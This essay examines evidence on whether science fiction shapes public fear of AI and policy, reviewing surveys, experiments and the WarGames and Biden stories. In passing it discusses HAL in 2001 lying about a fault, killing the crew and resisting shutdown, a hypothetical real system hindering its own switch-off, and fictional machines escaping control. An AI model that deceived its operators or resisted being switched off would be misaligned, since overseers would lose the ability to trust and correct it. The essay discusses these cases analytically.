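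Differences between men's and women's answers are a further reason to doubt that familiarity with the uprising story explains the fear. In the British survey, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than us. Yet in both American surveys, women viewed AI less favourably than men did. If the story were the main source of fear, one might expect men to have the less favourable views. The comparison is rough because the surveys come from two countries, and men and women may differ in many other ways that affect their views.

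Some people also gave reasons unrelated to films. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Many blamed companies, governments or their own lack of expertise, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" People who expect others to make decisions about a powerful technology without consulting them have some cause for concern, regardless of which films they have seen.

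Worry also varied widely between countries. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 33% of people in Canada gave answers that expressed worry, compared with about 30% in Australia, France and the United States, 14% in South Korea and 9% in India. Differences in local films and news might contribute, as might economic hopes or experience with technology. The Indian figure needs particular caution because members of online survey panels there often give the answers they think the researcher wants. The researchers also counted any mention of Skynet or *Terminator* as "futuristic", so a person who wrote only "Terminator" would not have counted as worried, though many such people surely were.

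### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

Brewer and colleagues looked for a link between watching science fiction and attitudes toward AI. They asked people how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked to others about new technology. They measured support for AI on a five-point scale, using questions about developing it, funding research and banning it. Six months later they interviewed 1,205 of them again.

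People who watched more science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI in March, and their support changed no differently from other people's by the autumn. People who mentioned science fiction as their first thought were also about as supportive as everyone else, but people who described AI as a Pandora's box were about a quarter of a point less supportive.

Even if the researchers had found a link, it would not show that the viewing caused the attitude. Existing distrust of machines may lead people to such films, or a third factor could affect both. For example, people who love computers may watch a lot of science fiction and also support AI, so the viewing would appear to produce support even if the films had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they think of and measure. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, politics, reliance on technology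 and several others.

Interviewing the same people twice let the researchers compare those who had equal support for AI in March but watched different amounts of science fiction, and see whose support had changed by September. This makes it less likely that the March attitude explains the result, but some unmeasured difference between the two groups could still have affected them during those six months. About 38% of the original sample also dropped out before the second interview.

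An average of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. If films made half of their viewers one point more supportive and the other half one point less, viewers as a whole would look exactly like non-viewers. Brewer and colleagues found some evidence of this when they considered news and conversation as well. With their rounded estimates, the predicted difference in later support for each step up in science fiction viewing is:

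0.02 + 0.06*N* − 0.09*T*

Here *N* is how often a person follows technology news and *T* is how often they talk about technology, each scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). For people who follow the news daily but seldom talk about technology, each step up in viewing is associated with 0.20 points more support. For those who talk about it daily but seldom follow the news, each step is associated with 0.25 points less support. For those who do both daily, the two nearly cancel, and each step is associated with 0.07 points less support.

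The researchers suggest that the news may have taught science fiction fans to see menacing machines as exaggerated, because 55% of the news stories they examined presented AI as progress and only 33% as a Pandora's box. Conversations may have favoured the menacing films because those are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but people may also have talked about technology because they were already becoming uneasy. Adding these combinations to the model raised the share of the variation in later attitudes it explains only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

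Answers to the question about viewing also provide no evidence about HAL, because the question covers every science fiction film and programme. A fan of friendly androids and a fan of killer computers would give the same answer.

Nader and colleagues found that people who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that it could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who learned about it from the news.

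Views of the films' realism seemed to matter more. Among people who considered entertainment a realistic guide to AI, 24% believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who considered it unrealistic. The researchers report a statistically significant relationship, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily arise by chance. Their test may also have included people with no opinion either way, which would explain the discrepancy.

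The other differences were larger and do not suggest that the audience was frightened. People who found the films realistic were less likely to say that AI could replace jobs (54% versus 69%) and more likely to be optimistic about AI's future. They were also much more likely to think they could feel affection for an AI. The direction of cause is again uncertain, since people may call a film realistic because it agrees with what they already believe.

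### After ChatGPT

In a 2019 survey by Kelley and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as from television reports. Only 13% mentioned their own experience of products that use AI. NatCen (2025), a British social research organisation, points out that people have interacted with AI directly since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

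The Budapest interviews suggest that direct experience with AI changes how people think about it. In the first round, some students had used nothing more advanced than Apple's assistant Siri, which they did not consider real AI, and their ideas often came mainly from science fiction. Many students in the second round had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first round had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever, while some in the second worried that it was already doing so.

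Using AI reassured some students, who thought it showed that the films exaggerate, but others wondered what might follow if a chatbot could already speak so fluently. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each round, so they can't show that any individual changed their mind. News coverage also changed a great deal between the rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

Recent British research focuses more on AI that people already encounter. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024 about their experience of eight specific uses of AI and their attitudes to each. This makes it possible to separate worry about one use from a general dislike of the technology. The answers aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when researchers asked mostly about AI as a whole.

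Jobs are prominent in the most recent polling. Simperl (2026), in *More fear than hope*, a presentation for a conference of BCS, the British computing society, reports that majorities support guaranteed retraining but also want to slow down to protect jobs. People are less gloomy about education. About 60% think educational institutions can prepare students at least fairly well for a job market shaped by AI. But asked about their own university, only 36% say it is preparing them well, and 26% say badly.

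Simperl adds that the public pays much less attention to AI than specialists do, and that the messages that reach people, especially women, are mostly about risks. Like Vicsek and Pinter, she wants different stories about AI. She also asks for tools that make everyone better off. Such tools would help somebody who expects to lose a job more than a hopeful film would.

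## What experiments find when people are exposed to fiction

Surveys don't establish whether frightening films make people afraid of AI, because people choose what they watch. A few researchers have therefore randomly assigned some people to see or think about a story and others not to. Their material included robots, dystopias and headlines about catastrophe. None of them showed participants *2001*, *Person of Interest* or *The Thing*, so their results bear on those works only indirectly.

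### The "killer robot" label

Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, argued in the New York Times that people worry too much about rogue machines. He called the killer robot story "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how such systems should operate. Others have made similar arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. An article from the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018) quotes the American analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether we would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The article adds that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers understand, and mostly for the worse.

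The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) had tested this idea in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, and they replied to Finn in an article for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also varied the order of the questions, so that half the sample had to think about the films before giving an opinion on the weapons. This technique, called priming, brings a subject to mind just before a question to see whether answers change.

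Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

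Carpenter had tested the label in an earlier survey, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. A Forbes writer had accused the campaign against these weapons of scare tactics, so Carpenter asked 500 Americans about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". Their answers were almost the same, with nearly 40% strongly opposed to the weapons. Chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points between groups of that size, so the survey could have missed a small effect, but it does count against the idea that the label created the opposition.

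Researchers randomly assigned the question order and the label, so both comparisons are fair tests of cause and effect. They didn't assign the films people had watched, so the greater opposition among heavy viewers is only a correlation. The result for fans who thought about the films first is somewhat stronger evidence, because researchers randomly chose which fans got the reminder. The reminder probably increased their opposition, but the experiment can't show that years of watching such films had made them more responsive to it.

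Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, had already noted that killer robots in American fiction vary widely and do not always rise up against people. She suspected that the robot uprising had become the popular image because people were already uneasy about machines that kill.

Their results are good evidence against the claim that films frighten the general public, but they only partly address Finn's argument. He was writing about decisions on how AI systems should operate, and engineers, officers and officials make many of those decisions. Young and Carpenter describe both Finn and themselves as science fiction fans. If fans are rare among the public but common among people who build or regulate AI, an effect on fans alone could still matter. Nobody in this experiment was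 making such a decision, so it can't show whether fiction affects those decisions.

### A film about a friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a whole film, which is far more exposure to fiction than a label. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which a service robot looks after an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory, and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film from the same summer with no robots. All 56 answered questions about care robots straight after the film and again about 16 days later.

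The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what service robots are for. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored 1.00 point higher than the control group on the day and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. This is perhaps not surprising, because one of the statements they rated was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and they had just watched a robot supporting an elderly man.

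Their willingness to use a care robot hardly changed. It was 0.16 points higher than the control group's on the day and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and chance could easily explain both differences. The study was so small that the results on the day are compatible with anything from a third of a point less willingness to two-thirds of a point more.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that the film led to greater acceptance by an indirect route. The film made students' idea of care robots 1.00 point clearer. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own principles and life. Each point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives the indirect effect:

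1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30

This estimate is statistically significant, but it is nearly twice the total effect of 0.16. The film's estimated effect through routes other than clarity or personal fit was only 0.03, so, by subtraction, the film must have reduced willingness by about 0.17 points through the remaining routes. Appel and colleagues suggest this is because a clearer idea of a new technology can also put people off it.

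Even the indirect effect is less certain than it looks. Only the film each student saw was randomly assigned. The other two steps are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and a student who already liked robots would probably score high on both personal fit and willingness. The questions also overlap. One is about whether students are reluctant to imagine robots supporting elderly people, and another is about whether they could imagine using one in their own old age. The experiment therefore shows that a film can teach people what a technology might do, but not that it makes them want the technology.

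*Robot & Frank* is also a poor substitute for *2001*. The researchers accept that a film presenting technology as the dangerous result of human pride might have made students less favourable. Two of them had earlier found that people who read a short story about a robot thought it less eerie than did people who read a factual leaflet about it. A story can evidently make a robot less disturbing, so science fiction does not always cause fear.

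Appel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people used information from a story less when answering questions about the real world if the story had a fantastic setting rather than an ordinary one. If this holds for films, viewers may treat events on a spaceship bound for Jupiter as less informative about the real world than events in an everyday setting.

### Stories of lost control and worry about jobs

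*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, a preprint, tested whether people can acquire a fear of losing their job to AI just by hearing about machines that control humans, without any experience of losing work. In an experiment with 314 people, those who encountered such narratives became more anxious that AI would replace them. The increase depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. It remained when the researchers accounted for how people generally judged their own worth and abilities.

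Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the claim about HAL, because its narratives were about machines gaining power over people. It also suggests that a story can produce a fear of something it doesn't describe, as when a person reads about a machine in command and ends up worrying about their wages. So although people in the surveys worried more about jobs and privacy than about takeover, takeover stories may still have influenced them.

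The researchers call their result the first causal evidence of its kind. A second study of 1,189 people found the same link between seeing AI as in control and worrying about jobs, and usefulness played the same role. But that study was observational, so worrying about jobs may have made AI seem more powerful, rather than the reverse. The experiment needs repeating, preferably with a well-known film and a second measurement some weeks later.

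### Dystopian fiction and political violence

The most extensive experiments with actual fiction were not about AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, used *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes teenagers fight to the death, and *Divergent*, another series about young people who rebel. People read a passage from one of the novels and watched scenes from the film. They then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government were, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

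In the first experiment, people who had seen no story gave armed rebellion an average score of 13 for how justifiable it was. The average was 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*. Across all three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the score from 20 to 27. Scores for violent protest rose by about as much, but the score for civil disobedience, which people already considered fairly easy to justify, stayed at about 74.

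In their article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe increases of seven to eight percentage points. The average answer moved that far along the slider but remained well towards the "never" end. These figures do not mean that 7% or 8% more people supported violence.

The second experiment tested whether violent scenes alone had the same effect. Clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are violent but show no unjust government, produced no significant change. In the third experiment, some people read and watched real news about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, in which security forces used tear gas and water cannon on crowds. The news had little effect on their views. Jones and Paris conclude that the story's lesson, that ordinary people may have to fight a cruel regime, matters more than its violence.

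The third experiment provides less clear support than the other two. Readers of *The Hunger Games* scored about five points higher than people who had seen nothing, for both violent protest and armed rebellion, but those differences could be due to chance. For violent protest, the difference from the news group was slightly larger and more reliable. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look only for an increase and so reach statistical significance more easily. The overall pattern is still well supported, because the two earlier experiments used different people and found similar increases.

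Jones and Paris found no sign that dark fiction makes audiences cynical, though many people believe it does. Trust in politicians did not fall, and support for open debate rose slightly. That is a good reason not to guess a story's effect from its mood. A viewer of *Person of Interest* might come away angrier about surveillance, more trusting of clever machines, or both.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

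The Royal Society argued in 2018 that false fears draw attention away from existing problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity as a whole. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

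These experiments used news rather than fiction. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Each person saw five headlines about catastrophe, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how serious they would be.

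People who saw headlines about catastrophe rated AI's ability to cause one higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms were also higher, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 points in the third, which is evidence against the idea that worry about catastrophe displaces other worries. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

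One result from the second experiment points the other way. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. On its own, that difference would be clearly significant. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of them would appear to succeed even if the headlines had no effect. When the researchers corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed significance. The third experiment was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

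In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. She was less careful when she announced the paper online and called the distant danger "sci-fi doom". The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to that phrase. The objection is reasonable, since nobody read any science fiction in the experiments.

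The experiments also don't test part of the Royal Society's argument. People can rate every danger highly on a scale, but parliamentary time and newspaper space are limited. Warnings of catastrophe could still displace discussion of other dangers there, even if individual readers stay worried about everything.

Campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction may not move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in a story about the end of humanity. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more readily over nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers have a practical interest in the answer because they work for advocacy and campaign organisations.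 Their finding is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a warning can make a disaster seem more credible without persuading anyone to act.

### How large the effects are

The experiments use different scales, but dividing each difference by the range of its scale allows a rough comparison. For example, a one-point difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is a quarter of the range.

| Experiment | What people saw | What changed | Share of the scale | When measured |
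|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Film with a friendly robot | Clear idea of care robots | +25%, then +24% | Same day, then about 16 days later |
| Appel and colleagues | Film with a friendly robot | Willingness to use one | +4%, then +3%, neither significant | Same day, then about 16 days later |
| Jones and Paris | Text and scenes from *The Hunger Games* | Armed rebellion seems justified | +7% | Same session |
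| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe | AI seems capable of catastrophe | +6% to +7% | Same session |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe | AI seems capable of immediate harm | +3% to +5%, the lower figure not significant | Same session |

The largest effect is on what people understood about a technology. Effects on opinions are much smaller, and only Appel and colleagues checked whether the effect they found lasted. A 7% change is not trivial if it lasts and affects millions of people, but it could also disappear within a day.

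These results are much weaker than some summaries of the field suggest. In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. They did not require the studies to be experiments, and they summarised the findings in words without combining the measurements. They also searched for phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes", which could favour papers that already assume an impact. Their conclusion may be correct, but this kind of review can't establish that the portrayals caused the fear.

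### Why one viewing can't stand in for decades

All of these experiments can measure only the effect of one more exposure to fiction. The control groups grew up in the same culture as everyone else, so their members had probably already seen killer robots on screen, or at least heard jokes about them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first frightening film adds 8 points to a person's fear of AI on a 100-point scale, and that each later film adds half as much as the one before. Five films raise the person's fear by 15.5 points (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5), but a sixth adds only 0.25. Researchers who showed the sixth film to half of a group of such people would find almost no effect and might conclude that films don't matter, even though films had caused all 15.5 points.

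Adding up many short experiments could just as easily lead to greatly exaggerating a film's influence, since a film may frighten people for an evening and leave no trace a month later. Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to media gradually shifts what people believe about the world, and neither kind of experiment captures such slow change. Surveys of viewing habits cover the right span of time, but they can't easily show whether viewing caused the beliefs, which is the problem experiments were meant to solve.

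The null results and the positive ones can both be right, because the experiments changed different things and measured different opinions. A label such as "killer robots" contains no argument, and most Americans who read it already opposed the weapons. *The Hunger Games* gives its audience a reason to side with the rebels, on a question many may never have considered. An average can also hide an effect on a minority, as it did with the science fiction fans. The results therefore shouldn't be combined into a single answer about whether fiction changes opinions.

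Newer designs could help separate the effects of different parts of a story. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses short descriptions of an AI called Corion. One experiment varies whether Corion is autonomous, and another varies whether it is sentient. Both then measure how harmful people think it is and how cautious they are about AI. HAL appears to be both autonomous and sentient, so a clip from *2001* could not show which quality alarmed the viewer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measures each person's views before and after reading about AI. Both times, participants also describe a conversation between a human and a chatbot, which tests whether they pick up the language they have just read.

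A proper test of how HAL or Samaritan affects viewers would need to borrow from both studies and last much longer. Researchers could pay a random half of several thousand volunteers to watch all five seasons of *Person of Interest*, then question everyone a year later about surveillance and job losses as well as takeover. Even that would measure only the effect of the series on top of everything the volunteers had already seen.

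## How journalists, campaigners and governments use the stories

The survey experiments tested ordinary Americans, but campaigners, reporters and officials do much of the public arguing about dangerous machines. They can use a film whether or not it frightens anyone. Mentioning the Terminator may get a headline, relax a tense meeting or make an opponent look silly. The two best-known claims that a film about a computer influenced an American president concern *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible*, not HAL, *Person of Interest* or the Thing.

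### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, who later tested the "killer robots" label with Young, studied the campaign for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed the campaign's main events as a participant. Scholars of international relations had often claimed that popular culture affects policy, but few had checked this by observing the people who make policy.

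The campaigners borrowed from fiction, beginning with their name. In Good Authority, Young and Carpenter explain that campaigners call the weapons "killer robots" to attract attention to a complex issue. In 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch.

Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the borrowing from fiction to the media and independent bloggers. Headlines in the bibliography of her 2016 study fit that description, including The Economist's "Terminator or Robocop?" and the Wall Street Journal's "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations".

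Mentioning the Terminator gets campaigners attention, but it also gives their opponents an easy reply. Carpenter recounts in a post for Duck of Minerva that some critics accused the campaign of "Hollywood paranoia". An NBC News writer asked whether hysteria about a "robopocalypse" could hold back technology that would save lives. At a conference on the weapons, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who favours developing them, complained of "pathos" and "hype".

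Carpenter also noticed that joking about science fiction can make an argument less tense and remind people who disagree about serious matters that they are all nerds. Such jokes may help a negotiation without changing anyone's opinion of the weapons.

Her study builds on what scholars call constitutive theories, which hold that a story helps to define what people are talking about. This is different from changing how much they worry about it. The phrase "killer robot" can group a sentry gun, an armed drone and a missile that picks its own target into a single category that a treaty might ban. The survey experiment could not have detected this influence, because everyone in it received the category ready-made, under one label or the other. But the influence is also very hard to measure, and interviews with campaigners can't show what they would have done without the films.

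### *WarGames* and Reagan's computer-security directive

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war because he thinks he has found a game. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since childhood and arranged for them to see the film at Camp David.

MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines interviews with extracts from *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war. In Kaplan's account, Reagan kept thinking about the film after he saw it. A few days later he described the plot to a meeting of cabinet members and congressmen, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than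 he thought. Kaplan writes that the question set off memos, working groups and studies that led to National Security Decision Directive 145.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | A top-secret directive on protecting public telecommunications |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | He asks Vessey whether it could happen |
| 13 June 1983 | NSDD-97, on telecommunications in a crisis or war |
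| About 15 June 1983 | Vessey answers |
| 17 November 1983 | NSDD-113, on officials' communications |
| 17 September 1984 | NSDD-145, on telecommunications and computers |

The dates are compatible with Kaplan's account, but much was already under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) describes a directive issued seven years before the film. NSDD-97, the White House's *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), is dated two days before Vessey's answer, so his inquiry can't have prompted it. NSDD-113 came after the screening, but the Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications* explains that it dealt with a different danger, foreign spies listening to officials in and around Washington.

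NSDD-145 itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), does not mention a film. It justifies the policy on the grounds that telephone networks and computers were merging into systems that outsiders could easily tap or enter, that foreign nations were already doing so extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. The directive also continued work begun under an earlier directive, PD-24, and replaced most of the rest of PD-24.

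Kaplan's account also suggests how officials used the president's question for their own purposes. Vessey's staff passed it to Don Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham supplied the alarming answer and then took charge of drafting the directive. The final text made the NSA's director the national manager for computer security and had the holder of Latham's own post chair the main committee. Congressman Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency such a role in Americans' daily lives, and Congress passed his bill to take the power away. The film may have prompted Reagan to ask about computers in June 1983, but Latham's background explains much more of the directive's contents.

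*WarGames* shows two dangers, a teenager who breaks into a military network and a computer that can't tell a game from a war. Only the break-in has an obvious counterpart in the directive. Reagan seems to have been at least as worried about the second danger. The Washington Times (2018) connects the film with his fear of an accidental launch and his support for a missile shield, but he had announced the shield a few months before he saw the film. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched it with him, told MEL Magazine that the film reinforced Reagan's wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but denied that films had changed his views on them or on the Soviet Union.

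David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly based their hero, says the Americans and the Russians both took weapons systems offline after the film and put more people in the chain of decision. He offers no document to support this. The declassified text of NSDD-145 contains no such rule, though at least one paragraph is missing from it.

The better evidence of political influence comes from Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says that in 1984 committees considering the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from *WarGames*, and that people in the debate called it a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Legislators who watch a clip in a hearing are using the film to understand or promote a bill. That doesn't prove they would have voted differently without it, but the link is more direct than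 the one between Reagan's question and what he signed fifteen months later.

So the film probably got a president to ask about computer security sooner, and perhaps more urgently, than he otherwise would have. It is much less likely that there would have been no policy without it.

### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's AI order

The story about Joe Biden is weaker, and it grew as journalists repeated it. On the morning of 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press published *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which describes how the order came about. Near the end, it reports that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* while relaxing at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity that sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy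 chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden, said that if the president had not already been worried about AI, it gave him plenty more to worry about.

Reed's remark was a joke about Biden, who was already worried about AI. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* went further and traced the start of his interest to the film, which contradicts what Reed said.

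The rest of the Associated Press report shows why that can't be right. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. He questioned technology executives and civil society groups, including at a San Francisco hotel in June, a month before the film opened. Leading companies had already promised the White House to include safety mechanisms, and the order built on those promises. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing for action on harms people were already suffering.

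Reed also said Biden had been impressed and alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by software that imitated a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien connect these experiences with particular parts of the order. They report that the prospect of false images and sounds led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material, and that he worried about older people getting calls from scammers who sounded like relatives. They don't connect the film with any part of the order. The part closest to its plot requires leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, but the companies' earlier promises are a more obvious source for that requirement.

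Reed's account is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that it didn't reassure him. But Reed was speaking for a White House that wanted coverage of its new order, and a president watching Tom Cruise fight an AI is a more appealing story for the press than two cabinet meetings.

### Thirty years of AI in the New York Times

Anecdotes about presidents show little of what newspaper readers normally see. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to read each one and judge whether it was really about AI, how hopeful it was, and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and concerns.

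Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of both kinds rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI also more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

That increase started from very little. The researchers found only 231 mentions of lost control in the whole period. They counted a concern if one of the three readers noticed it, because a stricter rule missed too many real cases. When they checked this method on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. The trend is probably real, since it also appeared in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, but its exact size is uncertain.

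Fast and Horvitz did not test whether fiction explains the surge in worry about AI, and their results are mixed. "Science fiction" was most strongly associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, well before the surge, but mentions of AI in fiction grew over the period. The examples they quote suggest that scientists and famous people gave reporters much of their material. In a 2009 article, computer scientists debate whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, and one from 2015 reports the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. But Fast and Horvitz themselves used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* to explain what they meant by "loss of control".

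The study covers one American newspaper and ends six years before ChatGPT was released, but Brewer and colleagues found a similar balance in more recent news. Neither result supports the idea that newspapers mostly portray AI as a threat like the one in *The Terminator*.

### What people claim when they mention HAL

Writers who bring HAL into a discussion of AI can make very different claims, and each needs different evidence. Some say the film was a prophecy that is starting to come true. Others say HAL is a useful example of a machine that does harm in pursuit of a goal, without malice. Others say HAL is a better warning than Skynet.

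A writer who calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* prophetic ought to say which part has come true, because a prophecy has to get more right than the ending. A real system that hindered people from switching it off would resemble HAL in that one respect, but it would not confirm Kubrick's or Clarke's explanation of HAL's breakdown.

The 2026 Mind Matters column that describes HAL as ranking its orders is an example of the second claim. It offers a clear way to explain how a system could kill without hating anybody.

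That reading doesn't explain well why HAL kills the three sleeping astronauts. Bowman says early in the film that they are the survey team, who will start work when the ship approaches Jupiter. A machine that cared only about the mission would have a strong reason to keep them alive. The columnist could reply that they might have helped Bowman disconnect HAL once they woke, and that HAL thought the mission needed a computer more than it needed surveyors. That is possible, but nobody in the film is about to wake them. HAL also reports a fault that doesn't exist, which does nothing for the mission. The reading illustrates a real concern about AI, but it doesn't fully explain the plot.

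Eden called the AI in *2001* subtler and more rational than Skynet in *Terminator*. The comparison is partly fair, because HAL has a useful job, its operators trust it, and it is already running the ship when something goes wrong. That is closer to how organisations adopt software than Skynet's war against humanity is. But both Kubrick and Clarke described HAL as neurotic, so "rational" is a strange word for it. HAL also pleads with Bowman and says it is afraid, which makes it a poor example of the indifference that worried Eden.

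### What *Person of Interest* predicted

Claims that *Person of Interest* was ahead of its time also need sorting into those about surveillance and those about AI, because the series covers both. Truthdig's claim that it "predicted" NSA surveillance holds up fairly well, though the word is generous because Nolan based the series partly on a real programme.

The claim that Person of Interest predicted today's AI is much stronger. The Machine's information is always accurate, and for years Finch doesn't let it speak. Language models are almost the opposite, since they were talking fluently to the public while still making many mistakes. The first two seasons would not have led viewers to expect a chatbot that invents sources.

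The io9 review that linked the series to Stephen Hawking's worries about AI makes a better case, because it concerns control rather than technical detail. An organisation can become dependent on any system it can't easily replace, so the government's retreat over the seized hard drive would be plausible even without a machine like Samaritan. But Samaritan has that power only because of Greer's fraud, and an article that presents the episode as a story about a machine escaping human control leaves him out.

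### Whether the shared stories help

One argument for using fiction is that a danger that hasn't happened yet is hard to discuss. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* defends the practice with examples such as *Blade Runner*, which people use to ask what makes someone human. A familiar plot gives everyone the same example and lets people without technical training join the discussion.

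*WarGames* shows that a film can draw a government's attention to a danger. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned the Defense Department about computer intruders for years without success. He then advised the film's writers, and after Reagan saw it, he asked the department about the same danger. In MEL Magazine, the social scientist David Kirby calls this "The WarGames Effect" and says that scientists have since worked on films in the hope of repeating it. He also cites two 1998 films about objects from space on a collision course with Earth. He says that people tended to giggle at the subject until the films came out, and that public hearings followed.

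The argument against using stories this way is that a good plot needs somebody to blame. Ware told the film's writers that a hacker could get into NORAD because staff left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. That is a management problem with a dull remedy, and most people remembered the hacker instead. Bankston says the film established the popular image of the hacker as a lone young man breaking into things, which he considers partly accurate and partly an unfair stereotype. Congress later passed laws aimed at people like the boy in the film rather than at the officers who had left a way in.

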